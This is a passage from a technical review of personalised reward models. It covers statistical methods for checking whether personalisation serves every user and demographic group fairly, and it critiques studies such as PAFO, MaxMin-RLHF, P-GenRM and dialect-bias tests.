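Raj used 4,000 repetitions of this method to get an interval of 7.59% to 9.42% for the reduction in rating error from PEBS. The standard error of the average gain over users can also be calculated directly, as the standard deviation of the users' gains divided by √U, where U is the number of users. Miller recommends comparing two models by their differences on the same questions. That advice applies here because both models tend to fail on the same difficult pairs, and subtracting one model's results from the other's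 removes much of that shared variation.

The ordinary bootstrap does not work for measures of spread. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that these measures are too high on average because sampling error adds to the measured inequality. If everyone's true accuracy is 65% and each person has 15 test pairs, the coefficient of variation will be about 0.19 and the Gini coefficient about 0.11, when both should be zero. Zhao and colleagues used 20 test pairs per simulated user, so the coefficients of variation they report also include some of this noise.

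Dividing people into more groups widens the gap that chance alone can produce between the best-served and worst-served groups. Suppose 1,000 independent test pairs come from people whom a model serves equally well, with 65% accuracy. If an evaluator splits them into two equal groups, the expected gap is 2.4 points. With ten equal groups, the expected gap between the best and the worst is nearly 15 points. A model could therefore seem to discriminate by country but not by gender only because there are more countries.

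For the variance, the correction is simple:

corrected variance = observed variance between groups − average sampling variance within groups

For example, if a group's accuracy A_g is measured on n independent pairs, its sampling variance can be estimated as A_g(1 − A_g)/n. This formula slightly underestimates the variance, which matters if each user counts as a separate group and n is small. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, but requires at least two pairs from each user.

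Bootstrapping adds a second round of sampling error, which must also be corrected. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 equal groups with the same true accuracy, so the true variance between groups was zero. Across 1,000 repetitions, the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained zero, while intervals corrected for both rounds of sampling error contained it 99.7% of the time. On a real income dataset, differences in a model's true positive rate between racial and age groups appeared statistically significant before this double correction but not after it.

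### Shrinkage and split samples

Shrinkage, which PEBS uses to pull uncertain results towards the average, also gives better estimates of accuracy for individual users and small groups. The weight is again τ² / (τ² + V), but τ² is now the true variance of accuracy between users and V is the sampling variance of one user's result. Suppose the average accuracy is 65%, the true standard deviation between users is 6 points, and the model gets 6 of one user's 15 pairs right, or 40%. Then τ² is 36 and V is about 152, so the user's own result gets a weight of 0.19 and the estimate becomes 60%.

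Several comparisons support shrinkage for small groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) found that two forms of shrinkage and a regression method estimated group performance much better than raw averages did. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024), a shrinkage estimator matched or beat both raw averages and regression on six of eight prediction tasks.

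Shrinkage also reduces the bias that comes from singling out the worst-looking group. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated drug trials in which the drug did not work for one subgroup. Raw estimates identified that subgroup as the worst 51% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple shrinkage method. Shrinkage also reduced the bias of the estimate for whichever subgroup looked worst from 0.29 to 0.11 on the study's scale. The 95% interval for that estimate contained the true value in 91% of simulations, up from 81%.

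Shrinkage can hide real harm. In the same simulations, it made the drug look slightly effective in the subgroup where it did nothing, while the raw estimate there was unbiased. Raj points out that shrinkage pulls people with little data furthest towards the average, and recommends a separate audit if those people tend to come from under-represented groups. An evaluator can reduce this risk by shrinking users towards their own group's average, and should also report the group's raw gain.

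Another remedy is to choose the worst-served users on one half of their test pairs and score them on the other half. If everyone's true accuracy is 65%, the users who looked worst on the first half will average 65% on the second, but if they are badly served, their accuracy will stay low. Pairs from the same conversation have to stay in the same half. The evaluator can swap the halves, repeat with other random splits, and average the results. With few pairs per user, the selection will include some users who scored badly by chance, so this method tends to understate how badly the worst-served users fare.

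Split samples are especially important for measuring gains among the users a model predicts worst. Suppose two models are each right 65% of the time for every user, but on 20% of pairs one is right and the other is wrong. With 15 test pairs per user, the first model averages 43% on the tenth of users for whom it scores lowest, and the second averages about 53% for those users. An evaluator who used the same pairs to choose these users and compare the models would find a 10-point gain where none exists. Choosing the users on one half of the pairs and comparing the models on the other half removes this false gain.

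### A decision rule and the data it needs

A reasonable rule is to adopt the personalised model only if it is better overall and no group is worse off by more than a set margin. In statistical terms:

1. The lower 95% confidence limit for the average gain over users is above zero.
2. For every group named in advance, the lower 95% confidence limit for that group's gain is above minus the margin.

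These are one-sided limits, each with a 5% chance of being too high. Evaluators should choose the groups and the margin before seeing the results. If they define a preference minority by support rate, they should calculate the rate from pairs they do not use for scoring.

The second condition requires evidence that the personalised model does not cause unacceptable harm. Suriyakumar and colleagues instead propose a test that assumes a group is unharmed until the data show otherwise, so it seldom detects harm in a small group. For model A, suppose the ten minority users have 15 test pairs each, and A and the shared model differ in correctness on 20% of those pairs. The standard error of the minority's gain is then about 3.7 points, even if all 150 pairs are independent, so the observed loss of four points is compatible with anything from a loss of ten to a gain of two. A test for significant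 harm would find none and accept A. The rule above would reject A because the data cannot exclude a loss of more than two points. Model B would pass easily, with a lower limit of about +6 points.

The number of pairs needed per group follows from a standard formula:

n = d × (1.645 + 0.842)² / m²

Here d is the share of pairs on which exactly one of the two models is right, and m is the margin. The value 1.645 gives a one-sided 5% test, so a model whose true effect is to lower the group's accuracy by the full margin has a 5% chance of passing. The value 0.842 gives 80% power, so a model with no effect on the group's accuracy has an 80% chance of passing. With d at 0.2 and a margin of two percentage points, n is about 3,100 pairs, or about 206 users with 15 pairs each.

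This figure still treats pairs as independent. Allowing for clustering by user multiplies it by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of pairs per user and ρ is the correlation between the models' differences on two pairs from the same user. If ρ is 0.05, the multiplier for 15 pairs is 1.7. The values of d and ρ used here are illustrative, and real ones would have to come from a pilot study.

| Margin | Pairs per group, if independent | Users per group, 15 pairs each | Users per group, with clustering |
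|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 12,400 | 824 | 1,400 |
| 2 points | 3,100 | 206 | 350 |
| 4 points | 770 | 52 | 88 |

Each group needs 350 users, so even PRISM's 1,396 participants could fill only three groups. A group needs less data if the model helps it. With a true gain of two points, about 770 independent pairs are enough to rule out a two-point loss.

A margin of two points is also large compared with the gains so far. MRM's like-for-like gain on PRISM was 0.7 points, so a model could pass even if one group lost more than twice as much as the average user gained. But testing with a margin of 0.7 points would require about 25,000 independent pairs per group. Cornelis and colleagues argue that the threshold should reflect what matters in practice rather than what is statistically convenient. If the available data cannot support a margin that small, the result should be reported as inconclusive.

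Cornelis and colleagues studied a model that predicted whether a patient would stay in hospital more than three days, using data from 13,337 patients. Adding age and race to the model raised overall accuracy by 0.26 points but lowered it by 2.16 points for non-white patients aged 18 to 45. The researchers wanted to know whether every group gained at least 0.2 points. They showed that, in the worst case, any test of this on their data would be wrong at least 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that a hospital would probably keep the generic model, which leaves out age and race.

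Requiring every group to pass makes a harmless model more likely to fail as more groups are tested, though it keeps the risk of wrongly approving a harmful model from rising. If each of four groups has an 80% chance of passing, and their results are independent, all four will pass only 41% of the time. Restoring the overall chance to 80% takes about 5,300 pairs per group instead of 3,100, before accounting for clustering. When evaluators instead search many groups for signs of harm, some will look harmed by chance. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across all the comparisons made, including those a researcher might have left out of the report.

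Some groups will always be too small for such a test. A developer can pool data from several studies, recruit more people from those groups, or keep the shared model for them until there is enough evidence. Keeping the shared model is straightforward for a group defined by country or age, if users disclose it. It is harder for a preference minority, because the system has to work out who belongs from the same few choices it uses for personalisation.

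## Users with rare preferences

A personalised reward model can represent every user's taste, but it may not learn to do so in training. Zhao and colleagues tested three personalised methods on simulated users, and all three predicted rare tastes less accurately than common ones. On PersonalLLM, two of them were even less accurate for the minority than the shared model was.

### Why pooled training favours common preferences

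With a shared model, the larger group wins. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different preferences, trained one reward model on both groups' choices, and varied the ratio between them:

| Majority users per minority user | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

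The minority loses 28 points in total, 22 of them by the time the other group is twice as large. When the groups prefer different responses, the shared model ranks the majority's choice first. Increasing the majority further raises the model's confidence in that ranking but cannot change the order.

A personalised model could rank the responses differently for each group, but it trains on data with the same imbalance. Suppose 100 users see the same two responses, and 85 choose A while 15 choose B. The model predicts each user's choice from the gap between the responses' scores, s + δ_u, where s is shared by all users and δ_u is specific to user u. This model can represent everyone's choice. All terms start at zero, so the model initially gives each user a 50% chance of choosing A.

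A training step moves each term in proportion to the errors it affects. An error here is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the user's actual choice, so every error starts at 0.5. The shared term has 85 errors of 0.5 moving it towards A and 15 moving it towards B, a net of 35 towards A. Each personal term has only one error of 0.5. With a step size of 0.01, the shared term moves 0.35 towards A, while a minority user's personal term moves only 0.005 towards B. The model now gives each minority user's choice a probability of 41%, down from 50%.

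As training continues, the majority's errors shrink, while the minority's stay large until the personal terms slowly grow enough to correct them. In this example, the majority's predictions are correct after one step and the minority's after about 300. Stopping early therefore hurts minority users most. Penalising large personal terms also hurts them most, because they need the largest ones. Zhao and colleagues trained for two passes through the PersonalLLM data and one through the DSP data.

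They give two reasons for the disparity. Common preferences appear in more of the data, and they produce more consistent training signals, since some users with rare preferences supply fewer or noisier pairs. The second reason is plausible for real people, but it cannot fully apply to their experiments, where the simulated users all supply the same number of pairs and never contradict themselves. The minority's signal is weaker there only because fewer users share its preferences.

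VPL, which infers a hidden vector for each user, can also collapse into one model shared by all users. Its training objective rewards accurate predictions but penalises the KL divergence between each user's vector distribution and a standard one. If the vector barely improves accuracy early in training, the easiest way to improve the objective is to give every user the standard distribution, which brings the penalty to zero.

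*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found this collapse on UltraFeedback with four types of simulated user. At all three penalty strengths and with both model sizes, no dimension of VPL's vector varied noticeably between users. Accuracy was about 57%, the same as for a shared model. The paper's remedy pairs each user with an imaginary user who has the opposite preferences, and trains the encoder to give the two mirrored vectors. With this and other changes, accuracy rose to about 62%.

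A vector that varies is not necessarily useful. At one setting, with two types of user and the larger model, 91% of the dimensions in VPL's vector varied, but VPL's accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 62.6% for the shared model.

### One minority user among eight

Dong and colleagues published accuracy for each of their eight simulated users in PersonalLLM. One of these users agrees with the majority vote on only 33% of pairs.

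| Model | Minority user | Lowest of the other seven | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 35% | 58% | 72% |
| VPL | 35% | 58% | 72% |
| Shared, with the user's ID in the prompt | 36% | 69% | 73% |
| P-RLHF (learned user embeddings) | 57% | 83% | 84% |
| Separate model for each user | 71% | 73% | 81% |
| GPO | 81% | 46% | 72% |

The shared model's 35% accuracy for this user is close to the user's 33% agreement with the majority, as expected from a model that has learned the majority's preferences. P-RLHF has the best average accuracy, but it raises this user's accuracy only to 57%, while reversing every prediction of the shared model would give 65%.

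A separate model does much better for the minority user because no one else's choices influence it. However, it can't learn from what users have in common, and two of the other seven users score 2 and 5 points lower than with the shared model. GPO, the meta-learning method, has the same average as the shared model but benefits different users. The minority user gains 46 points, while another user drops from 82% to 46%.

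VPL's figures match the shared model's for all eight users. A collapsed vector would produce this match, although a copying error in the table could also explain it.

These results come from a single minority user, simulated by a reward model, that supplied as much data as the other users. Zhao and colleagues tested some of the same methods on PersonalLLM with only 20 training pairs per user, and the methods ranked differently. GPO's minority accuracy was 34%, the lowest of any method, while P-RLHF reached 70%. The two studies also used different users and base models, so the amount of data may not be the only cause. A method's high accuracy for minority users in one simulation may not carry over to another.

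### How PAFO trains and combines specialists

Zhao and colleagues developed PAFO to help minorities without harming the majority. To test it, they built two populations with known minorities:

- In PersonalLLM, they simulated 100 users with 20 training pairs and 20 test pairs each. Every pair sets the response a user likes best, out of eight, against the one that user likes least. The 15 users with the lowest support rates form the minority.
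- In DSP, they gave each of 500 users one preferred style. Academic style has 60% of users and business style 25%. Entertainment, literary and plain styles have 5% each, and these three groups are the minorities. Each pair sets the user's preferred style against one of the other four, picked at random.

One user in the literary group, for example, wants answers in rhyming verse, even to a question about job hunting. The ordinary personalised model scored the verse 3.8 points below a numbered list from "an experienced researcher", while PAFO scored it 0.7 points above the list.

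PAFO has four steps:

1. Train a personalised reward model on everyone's pairs. It uses P-RLHF's learned embedding for each user ID and also reads some of the user's past preferred responses. Because the majority dominates its training, this model serves as the majority specialist.
2. For each minority group, continue training a copy of that model on the group's own pairs. These copies are the minority specialists.
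3. Copy one of the minority specialists, picked at random, to create the student, which will become the final model.
4. Train the student on everyone's pairs to predict the users' actual choices and to match the probabilities given by the specialist for each user's group.

The last step is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Its objective is

loss = α × (loss on actual choices) + (1 − α) × (cross-entropy between the specialist's and the student's probabilities).

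Suppose a literary user chose the verse. The literary specialist gives this choice a probability of 82%, while the student gives it 38%. The first part of the loss pushes the student's probability towards 100%. The second part pushes it towards 82%, so the student also learns how strong the preference is. For a majority user's pair, the majority specialist supplies the target, which helps prevent the student from getting worse at predicting majority preferences.

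| Model | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Penalty on differences between users | 71.3% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 79.0% |
| Extra weight on minority pairs | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
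| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |

Most of the minority's improvement comes from ordinary personalisation. P-RLHF raises minority accuracy over the shared model by 14 points on PersonalLLM and 38 on DSP, with little effect on the majority. PAFO adds about five more points on each. The accuracy gap between the majority and the minority is still 16 points on PersonalLLM, about half the shared model's 31.

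The design of the DSP dataset makes a score as low as the shared model's 31.5% almost inevitable. A model that perfectly ranked the five styles by popularity would put the three minority styles last. Users who prefer those styles would then average 25%, because the model could be right only when the rejected response was also in a minority style.

For minority users, PAFO's student keeps 29% of the minority specialist's improvement over P-RLHF on PersonalLLM and 37% on DSP. It also avoids the specialists' large losses for majority users, which were 15 points on PersonalLLM and 29 on DSP. Using the right specialist for each user seems to matter. When the student learned only from the majority specialist, minority accuracy was 71.3% on PersonalLLM and 69.6% on DSP, about the same as for P-RLHF.

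### How far the PAFO results can be trusted

The PersonalLLM minority has only 300 test pairs, 20 from each of 15 users, so PAFO's lead over reweighting is just five pairs, 225 correct against 220. Even if the two models had disagreed on only those five pairs, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.06, and any further disagreements would weaken the evidence. On DSP, PAFO leads reweighting by 26 pairs in 1,500, which would be significant only if the models disagreed on fewer than about 12% of pairs. PAFO's 72-pair lead over P-RLHF on DSP is much more secure.

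Reweighting was also tested only with small weights. Zhao and colleagues tried weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 on minority pairs, but a 15% minority would need a weight of 5.7 to count as much in total as the other 85%. Among the weights that improved fairness, they reported the one that was best for the majority. A larger weight might have helped the minority more, though it would probably have reduced accuracy for the majority further. On DSP, reweighting already made 46 more correct predictions than P-RLHF for the minority and 172 fewer for the majority.

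The 15 minority users probably represent only two or three distinct tastes. Zhao and colleagues set α, the parameter that controls how much PersonalLLM users differ, to 0.001. At that value, about 96% of users put more than 99% of their weight on a single reward model, so the 100 users fall into roughly ten clusters with nearly identical preferences. This makes the test easier, because each minority user's 20 pairs are supplemented by those of several others with almost the same taste. A real person with unusual preferences may have no such near matches in the data.

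The test also includes no unseen users, which is a more basic limitation. The model learned each user's embedding from that user's training pairs, so a new user would not have one. The past responses in the prompt could help a new user, but this experiment does not measure how much.

PAFO was not tested on new users. This matters because its main selling point is that it needs no group labels after training, and the developer already has labels for the users in this experiment. Sending each of these users to the matching specialist model would give 86.7% accuracy for the PersonalLLM minority and 89.3% for the majority. Compared with PAFO, this is 12 points better for the minority and two points worse for the majority, with about the same overall accuracy. On DSP, the minority would gain eight points over PAFO and the majority would lose only 0.3. This approach requires storing more than one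 model, but the strongest reason to prefer PAFO is that a new user's group is unknown.

The theory behind PAFO doesn't fill this gap. Zhao and colleagues prove that a distillation step is a combination of the directions that would help each group, plus an error term. The weights are never negative if each specialist is at least as confident in the user's choice as the student is. But ordinary pooled training also combines these directions with non-negative weights, set by the groups' sizes, and it can still harm a minority. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the distillation step is close to one that helps every group, but only if the error term is small.

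Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check their results with people and that they assume preferences stay the same between training and testing.

### Groups that a model forms for itself

Zhang and colleagues' work on P-GenRM provides evidence from real people. The model writes a new description of the user and new scoring criteria for each request, using three of the user's past choices and any criteria the user has stated.

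Training has three stages. The model first imitates reasoning written by OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then gives it one point for ranking the user's preferred response first and up to half a point for covering the user's criteria, as judged by another language model. The last stage adds progressively harder pairs.

Zhang and colleagues group similar users by converting the written descriptions into embeddings and sorting these into 50 clusters. P-GenRM can then score a response several times and average the results with scores based on the histories of similar users in the same cluster.

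| Model (8 billion parameters) | Accuracy on PRISM |
|---|---|
| Shared reward model, fine-tuned | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one attempt | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 attempts | 66.7% |
| P-GenRM, 32 attempts | 67.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 attempts plus 8 similar users | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 8 similar users only | 57.7% |

Raising the number of attempts from one to 16 adds a little over one point, and including eight similar users adds about the same amount. But 32 attempts without similar users do nearly as well, so part of the second gain may come from averaging more scores. With only similar users' histories, the model scores below the shared baseline. A single attempt beats the shared model by two points, but that lead may come partly from o3's reasoning, which P-GenRM learned from and the shared model did not.

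Zhang and colleagues used the same clusters to check whether small groups fare worse. The clusters contain 18 to 930 samples, with a median of 105. P-GenRM's accuracy is 0.6532 averaged over all samples and 0.6521 averaged over clusters, with each cluster weighted equally. They conclude that the model does not overfit to majority personas.

The comparison of averages tests something narrower than equal service. The difference between the two is

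average over samples − average over groups = Cov(group size, group accuracy) / average group size.

Nearly equal averages therefore show only that large clusters are not systematically better served than small ones. Accuracy could still vary widely among the small clusters, since their average would be 65% even if half had 80% accuracy and the other half 50%.

Accuracy in individual clusters ranges from 58.1% to 75.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 4.7 points if each cluster had 105 independent samples and a true accuracy of 65%, so the results give no sign that any cluster fares worse than the rest. But with clusters this small, the test would miss a moderate loss in one of them.

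A more serious problem is that the clusters depend on the model's own descriptions of users. If P-GenRM fails to detect a user's rare taste, it will describe that person as an ordinary user and put them in an ordinary cluster. Suppose that 15% of users have rare tastes, that the model misses all of them, and that these users are spread evenly across the clusters. If its accuracy is 40% for them and 70% for everyone else, every cluster will have an accuracy of 65.5%. The two averages will then be identical, and neither will show that the model is less accurate for users with rare tastes.

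The clusters also group descriptions rather than people. P-GenRM writes a new description for each request, so one person can appear in several clusters, and poor service to that person may not show up in any of them.

Groups that a model creates itself can still reveal some neglect, especially by other models. A fine-tuned shared model with 70 billion parameters scored 63.4% over samples but 60.6% over clusters. Sampling error would not easily explain this 2.8-point drop, which suggests that the clusters capture real differences and that the shared model does worse in the smaller ones. However, the comparison may favour P-GenRM, because the small clusters contain the cases in which its own description included something distinctive.

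Evaluators would do better to form groups from choices they withhold from the model. *Community Alignment* allows this for prompts that many people judged, but PRISM has no such prompts.

### Training for the worst-off group

Other methods try to prevent neglect by focusing on whichever group currently fares worst. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, applies this idea to the policy. It first groups annotators by assigning each one to the reward model that best explains their choices. It then retrains the reward models and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During policy training, it repeatedly finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score, and updates the policy to raise that score.

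Worst-group training produces one policy for all groups, so when their preferences conflict, at least one group won't get what it wants. A policy that adapts to the user could give each group what it wants, which is a strong argument for personalisation over worst-group training.

Chakraborty and colleagues nevertheless found little cost to the majority. They trained policies for three pairs of simulated groups and asked GPT-4 how often each policy's answers beat those of the original model. Each cell gives the majority's result first, then the minority's:

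| Policy trained with | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Shared reward model, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |
| MaxMin | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

MaxMin is ahead for both groups in every column, so its policies probably learned improvements that both groups liked. But the test used only 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about seven points, and a real loss of several points for the majority could easily go unnoticed. MaxMin's reward models also seem to have learned from groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with the first row, where its advantage is smaller.

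*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the same principle without a separate reward model, training the policy directly on preference pairs to reduce the worst group's loss. It warns that this often harms average performance, and proposes a compromise:

loss = (1 − χ) × (weighted average of the groups' losses) + χ × (largest group loss).

At χ = 0 this is ordinary training, and at χ = 1 only the worst-off group counts. Suppose the average weights an 85% majority and a 15% minority by their size, the minority has the larger loss, and χ is 0.5. The minority then has 57.5% of the total weight, so each of its members counts almost eight times as much as a member of the majority. Choosing χ makes the trade-off explicit, but somebody still has to decide how much the majority's loss may rise to reduce the minority's.

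The worst-off group is hard to identify because, as Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) note in *SharedRep-RLHF*, preference pairs determine a group's rewards only up to an added constant. A different constant for one group could make another group look worst off and redirect all of MaxMin's training. They restrict the form of the reward function so that groups become comparable. This solves the problem mathematically but doesn't establish that real groups' scores are on the same scale.

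Mukherjee and colleagues' main criticism of MaxMin is that it works poorly when the worst-off group is also small. MaxMin fits each group's reward model to that group's pairs alone, and the estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, a 1% minority has 100, so its error would be about ten times as large as with the full dataset. When they repeated MaxMin's film-review experiment, the minority had to make up about 20% of the data before it came close to parity with the majority.

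The paper's alternative, SharedRep, learns a set of basis rewards from everyone's preference pairs and gives each group its own weights on them. The paper derives an error bound for every group that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. This bound cannot hold without further conditions, because a group that supplied a single pair would reveal almost nothing about its weights. The basic idea is still sound, because learning a few weights for a minority takes fewer pairs than learning a whole reward model.

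Both methods were tested on film reviews and school mathematics. In the mathematics task, the majority mostly wants short solutions, while the minority mostly wants solutions that proceed through guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. A MaxMin policy trained on the true rewards scores 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

| Minority share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
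|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

SharedRep is better for small minorities, but MaxMin scores higher in mathematics once the minority reaches 15%. A group with enough data of its own may be better off with a separate reward model than with features that mostly reflect other people. MaxMin's mathematics score also falls from 0.24 to 0.14 as the minority grows from 1% to 5%, which suggests that results vary between training runs by far more than the reported errors of 0.002 to 0.004. These results cover only the minority, so they don't measure either method's effect on the majority.

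All of these experiments use simulated groups with built-in differences. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) instead uses real choices by PRISM participants, grouped by country. For each minority group, it discards the pairs where a participant's choice matches a global reward model's ranking, then fine-tunes a reward model on a weighted set of the remaining pairs. This is meant to focus the scarce data on what is distinctive about the group.

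When users are inconsistent, this filter can make noise look like a rare preference. Suppose that people in one country have exactly the tastes that the global model predicts, but choose against them at random on 35% of pairs. The filter removes the 65% of pairs that reflect their tastes and keeps only the exceptions. Training on those pairs pushes the model towards the opposite of what these people want. The new model would score very well on pairs filtered the same way, but on unfiltered pairs a fully reversed model would be right only 35% of the time, compared with 65% for the global model.

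## Demographic groups

Evaluators who group people by country, age or education can run two kinds of test on a reward model. A prediction test measures whether the model predicts the choices of each group's members equally well. A scoring test measures whether it gives comparable texts different scores depending on the group that wrote them or the group they describe.

A reward model can pass a test of how it scores responses but fail a test of how well it predicts each group's choices, or the reverse. For example, a model that rewards only length gives the same answer the same score whether the user is 30 or 75, so it passes a scoring test by age. But if younger people mostly prefer long answers and older people mostly prefer short ones, it predicts older people's choices badly. Another model might take a point off any response in a regional dialect, and so fail a scoring test by dialect.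 If every response in the data is in standard English, the penalty never applies, and the model may predict dialect speakers' choices as well as anyone else's.

A reward model can produce unfair scores because it predicts people's choices accurately. If participants in every group tend to choose answers that repeat a stereotype, an accurate model will give those answers high scores.

Only a prediction test can show which groups gain from personalisation. Much of the published evidence comes instead from scoring tests of shared models.

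### Scores for expert writing in eight fields

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests how eight shared reward models score text from different occupational groups. The groups are eight research fields, from physics to economics, each represented by 2,000 papers from the preprint server arXiv. Each prompt asks for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the response is the paper's own abstract. Song and colleagues assume that the abstracts are equally good in every field because experts wrote them all, so a fair model should give each field the same average score.

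For every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields had significantly different average scores. But with 2,000 abstracts per field, a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation is enough for significance. The published statistics imply that the field explains between 3% and 18% of the variation in scores, depending on the model.

Differences between the texts could account for all of this. Abstracts in different fields vary in length, notation, style and topic, and the test controls for none of these. For five of the other seven models, the field averages correlate above 0.8 with those of Nemotron-4-340B, the highest-ranked model in the test. Song and colleagues suspect a systemic bias, but the same pattern would appear if length or notation affected every model's scores. The abstracts also provide no evidence about what physicists or economists want from a chatbot.

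A more basic problem is that the comparison is between responses to different prompts. In a model trained on preference pairs, only the gap between two responses to the same prompt matters. Adding three points to every response to a physics prompt would change the field averages, but not the model's predicted choices, the response that best-of-n selects, or which policy is best under the standard training objective. A lower average for economics therefore doesn't mean that economists get worse answers. Some reward models learn from absolute ratings, which makes their averages easier to compare across prompts, but the texts still differ. A better test would pair each abstract with a worse version and check whether the model scores the original higher equally often in every field.

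Song and colleagues also conclude that better reward models are fairer. The two models that ranked highest on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, had the smallest normalised differences between fields (12% for Nemotron and 10% for ArmoRM, against 40% to 263% for the other six). This measure divides the largest gap between fields by the average score. The zero point of most reward scores is arbitrary, so adding a constant to every score changes the measure without changing any ranking. For example, if two fields average 1 and 3, the measure is 100%, but adding 8 to every score cuts it to 20%. Field explains about 16% of the variation in Nemotron's scores, and Nemotron is the second least fair of the eight models by that measure.

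### The same content in two dialects

Parallel texts in two dialects come closer to holding content constant. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American English, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight models' average scores differed significantly between dialects. Across all ten models, answers to algorithm problems scored 0.43 higher when the problem was in standard English, but answers to planning problems scored 0.14 higher when the problem was in African American English. All the effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

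Here too, the scores are for different prompts, because only the wording of the problem changes. The results show that the models respond to dialect, but not that they would choose a worse answer for anyone.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models are less accurate at choosing between responses when the text is in African American English. They used fixed rules to rewrite the prompts and both responses in 1,843 preference pairs from RewardBench, then ran 17 reward models on both versions. Every model was less accurate on the rewritten pairs, by an average of 4 points, and the drop was significant for 12 models. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the user asked for a partner's phone PIN, but preferred a response that gave the number when the same request was in African American English.

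This result matters more to users because it concerns the ranking of two responses to the same prompt. It is still not a full prediction test, because it uses RewardBench's own labels rather than preferences collected from speakers of African American English. Some of those labels assume that the stronger model wrote the better response.

The rewriting may also have caused part of the drop. Speakers rated text produced by one of the two sets of rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. A scoring test in the same paper suggests that unnatural wording affects scores. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher than the rule-based rewrite. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, only six models significantly favoured mainstream English, while nine favoured African American English. The second set consists largely of tweets, scored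 without a prompt, so unnatural wording is not the only possible explanation.

Mire and colleagues also found that the models favour replies in mainstream English even when the user writes in African American English. Whether this is harmful depends partly on what those users want, since some may prefer a chatbot that doesn't imitate their dialect. Finding out what they want requires data on which replies they choose, which a scoring test doesn't provide.

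### Whose opinions reward models reflect

Surveys record what each group's members think, but not which chatbot responses they prefer. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used survey data to compare seven open reward models with 60 American demographic groups on 493 opinion questions. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and a softmax turned the scores into percentages. The paper calculates a model's alignment with a group by dividing the distance between the model's percentages and the group's by the largest possible distance, then subtracting the result from 1.

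Alignment varied more between models than between groups. In a similar comparison with all PRISM participants, alignment ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the ranking of groups by alignment was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Alignment was highest for people from the American South and people with less formal education, and lower for some religious groups and people with strong political views.

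These figures depend on both which answers a model prefers and how widely it spreads its scores. Suppose that 60% of a group answers yes and 40% answers no. A model that scores yes 3 points higher predicts 95% yes, which gives an alignment of 0.65. A model that scores no 0.2 points higher predicts 45% yes, which gives an alignment of 0.85, even though it prefers the less popular answer. A model with nearly equal scores will also seem closest to the groups that are most divided among themselves. This could explain why people with strong political views, who probably agree with each other more, scored poorly under every model. The study therefore gives weak evidence about whose choices a reward model would predict best.

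### The missing breakdown

A brief search found no study that reports the gain from personalisation for unseen users by demographic group. Zhao and colleagues compared only common and rare preferences, in simulated users.

The closest result for real people is Raj's report that the improvement from PEBS held across 34 subsets of the PRISM data, some of them demographic. But PEBS improves only predicted ratings, so this doesn't show whether personalised rankings help one group more than another.

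PRISM already contains the attributes needed for a first analysis. Researchers could average the personalisation gain by group in any of the published tests on unseen users. Since a two-point margin can require about 350 people per group, the analysis could cover gender and a few broad regions or age bands, but not individual countries, except those with the largest samples.

### What demographic attributes add to prediction

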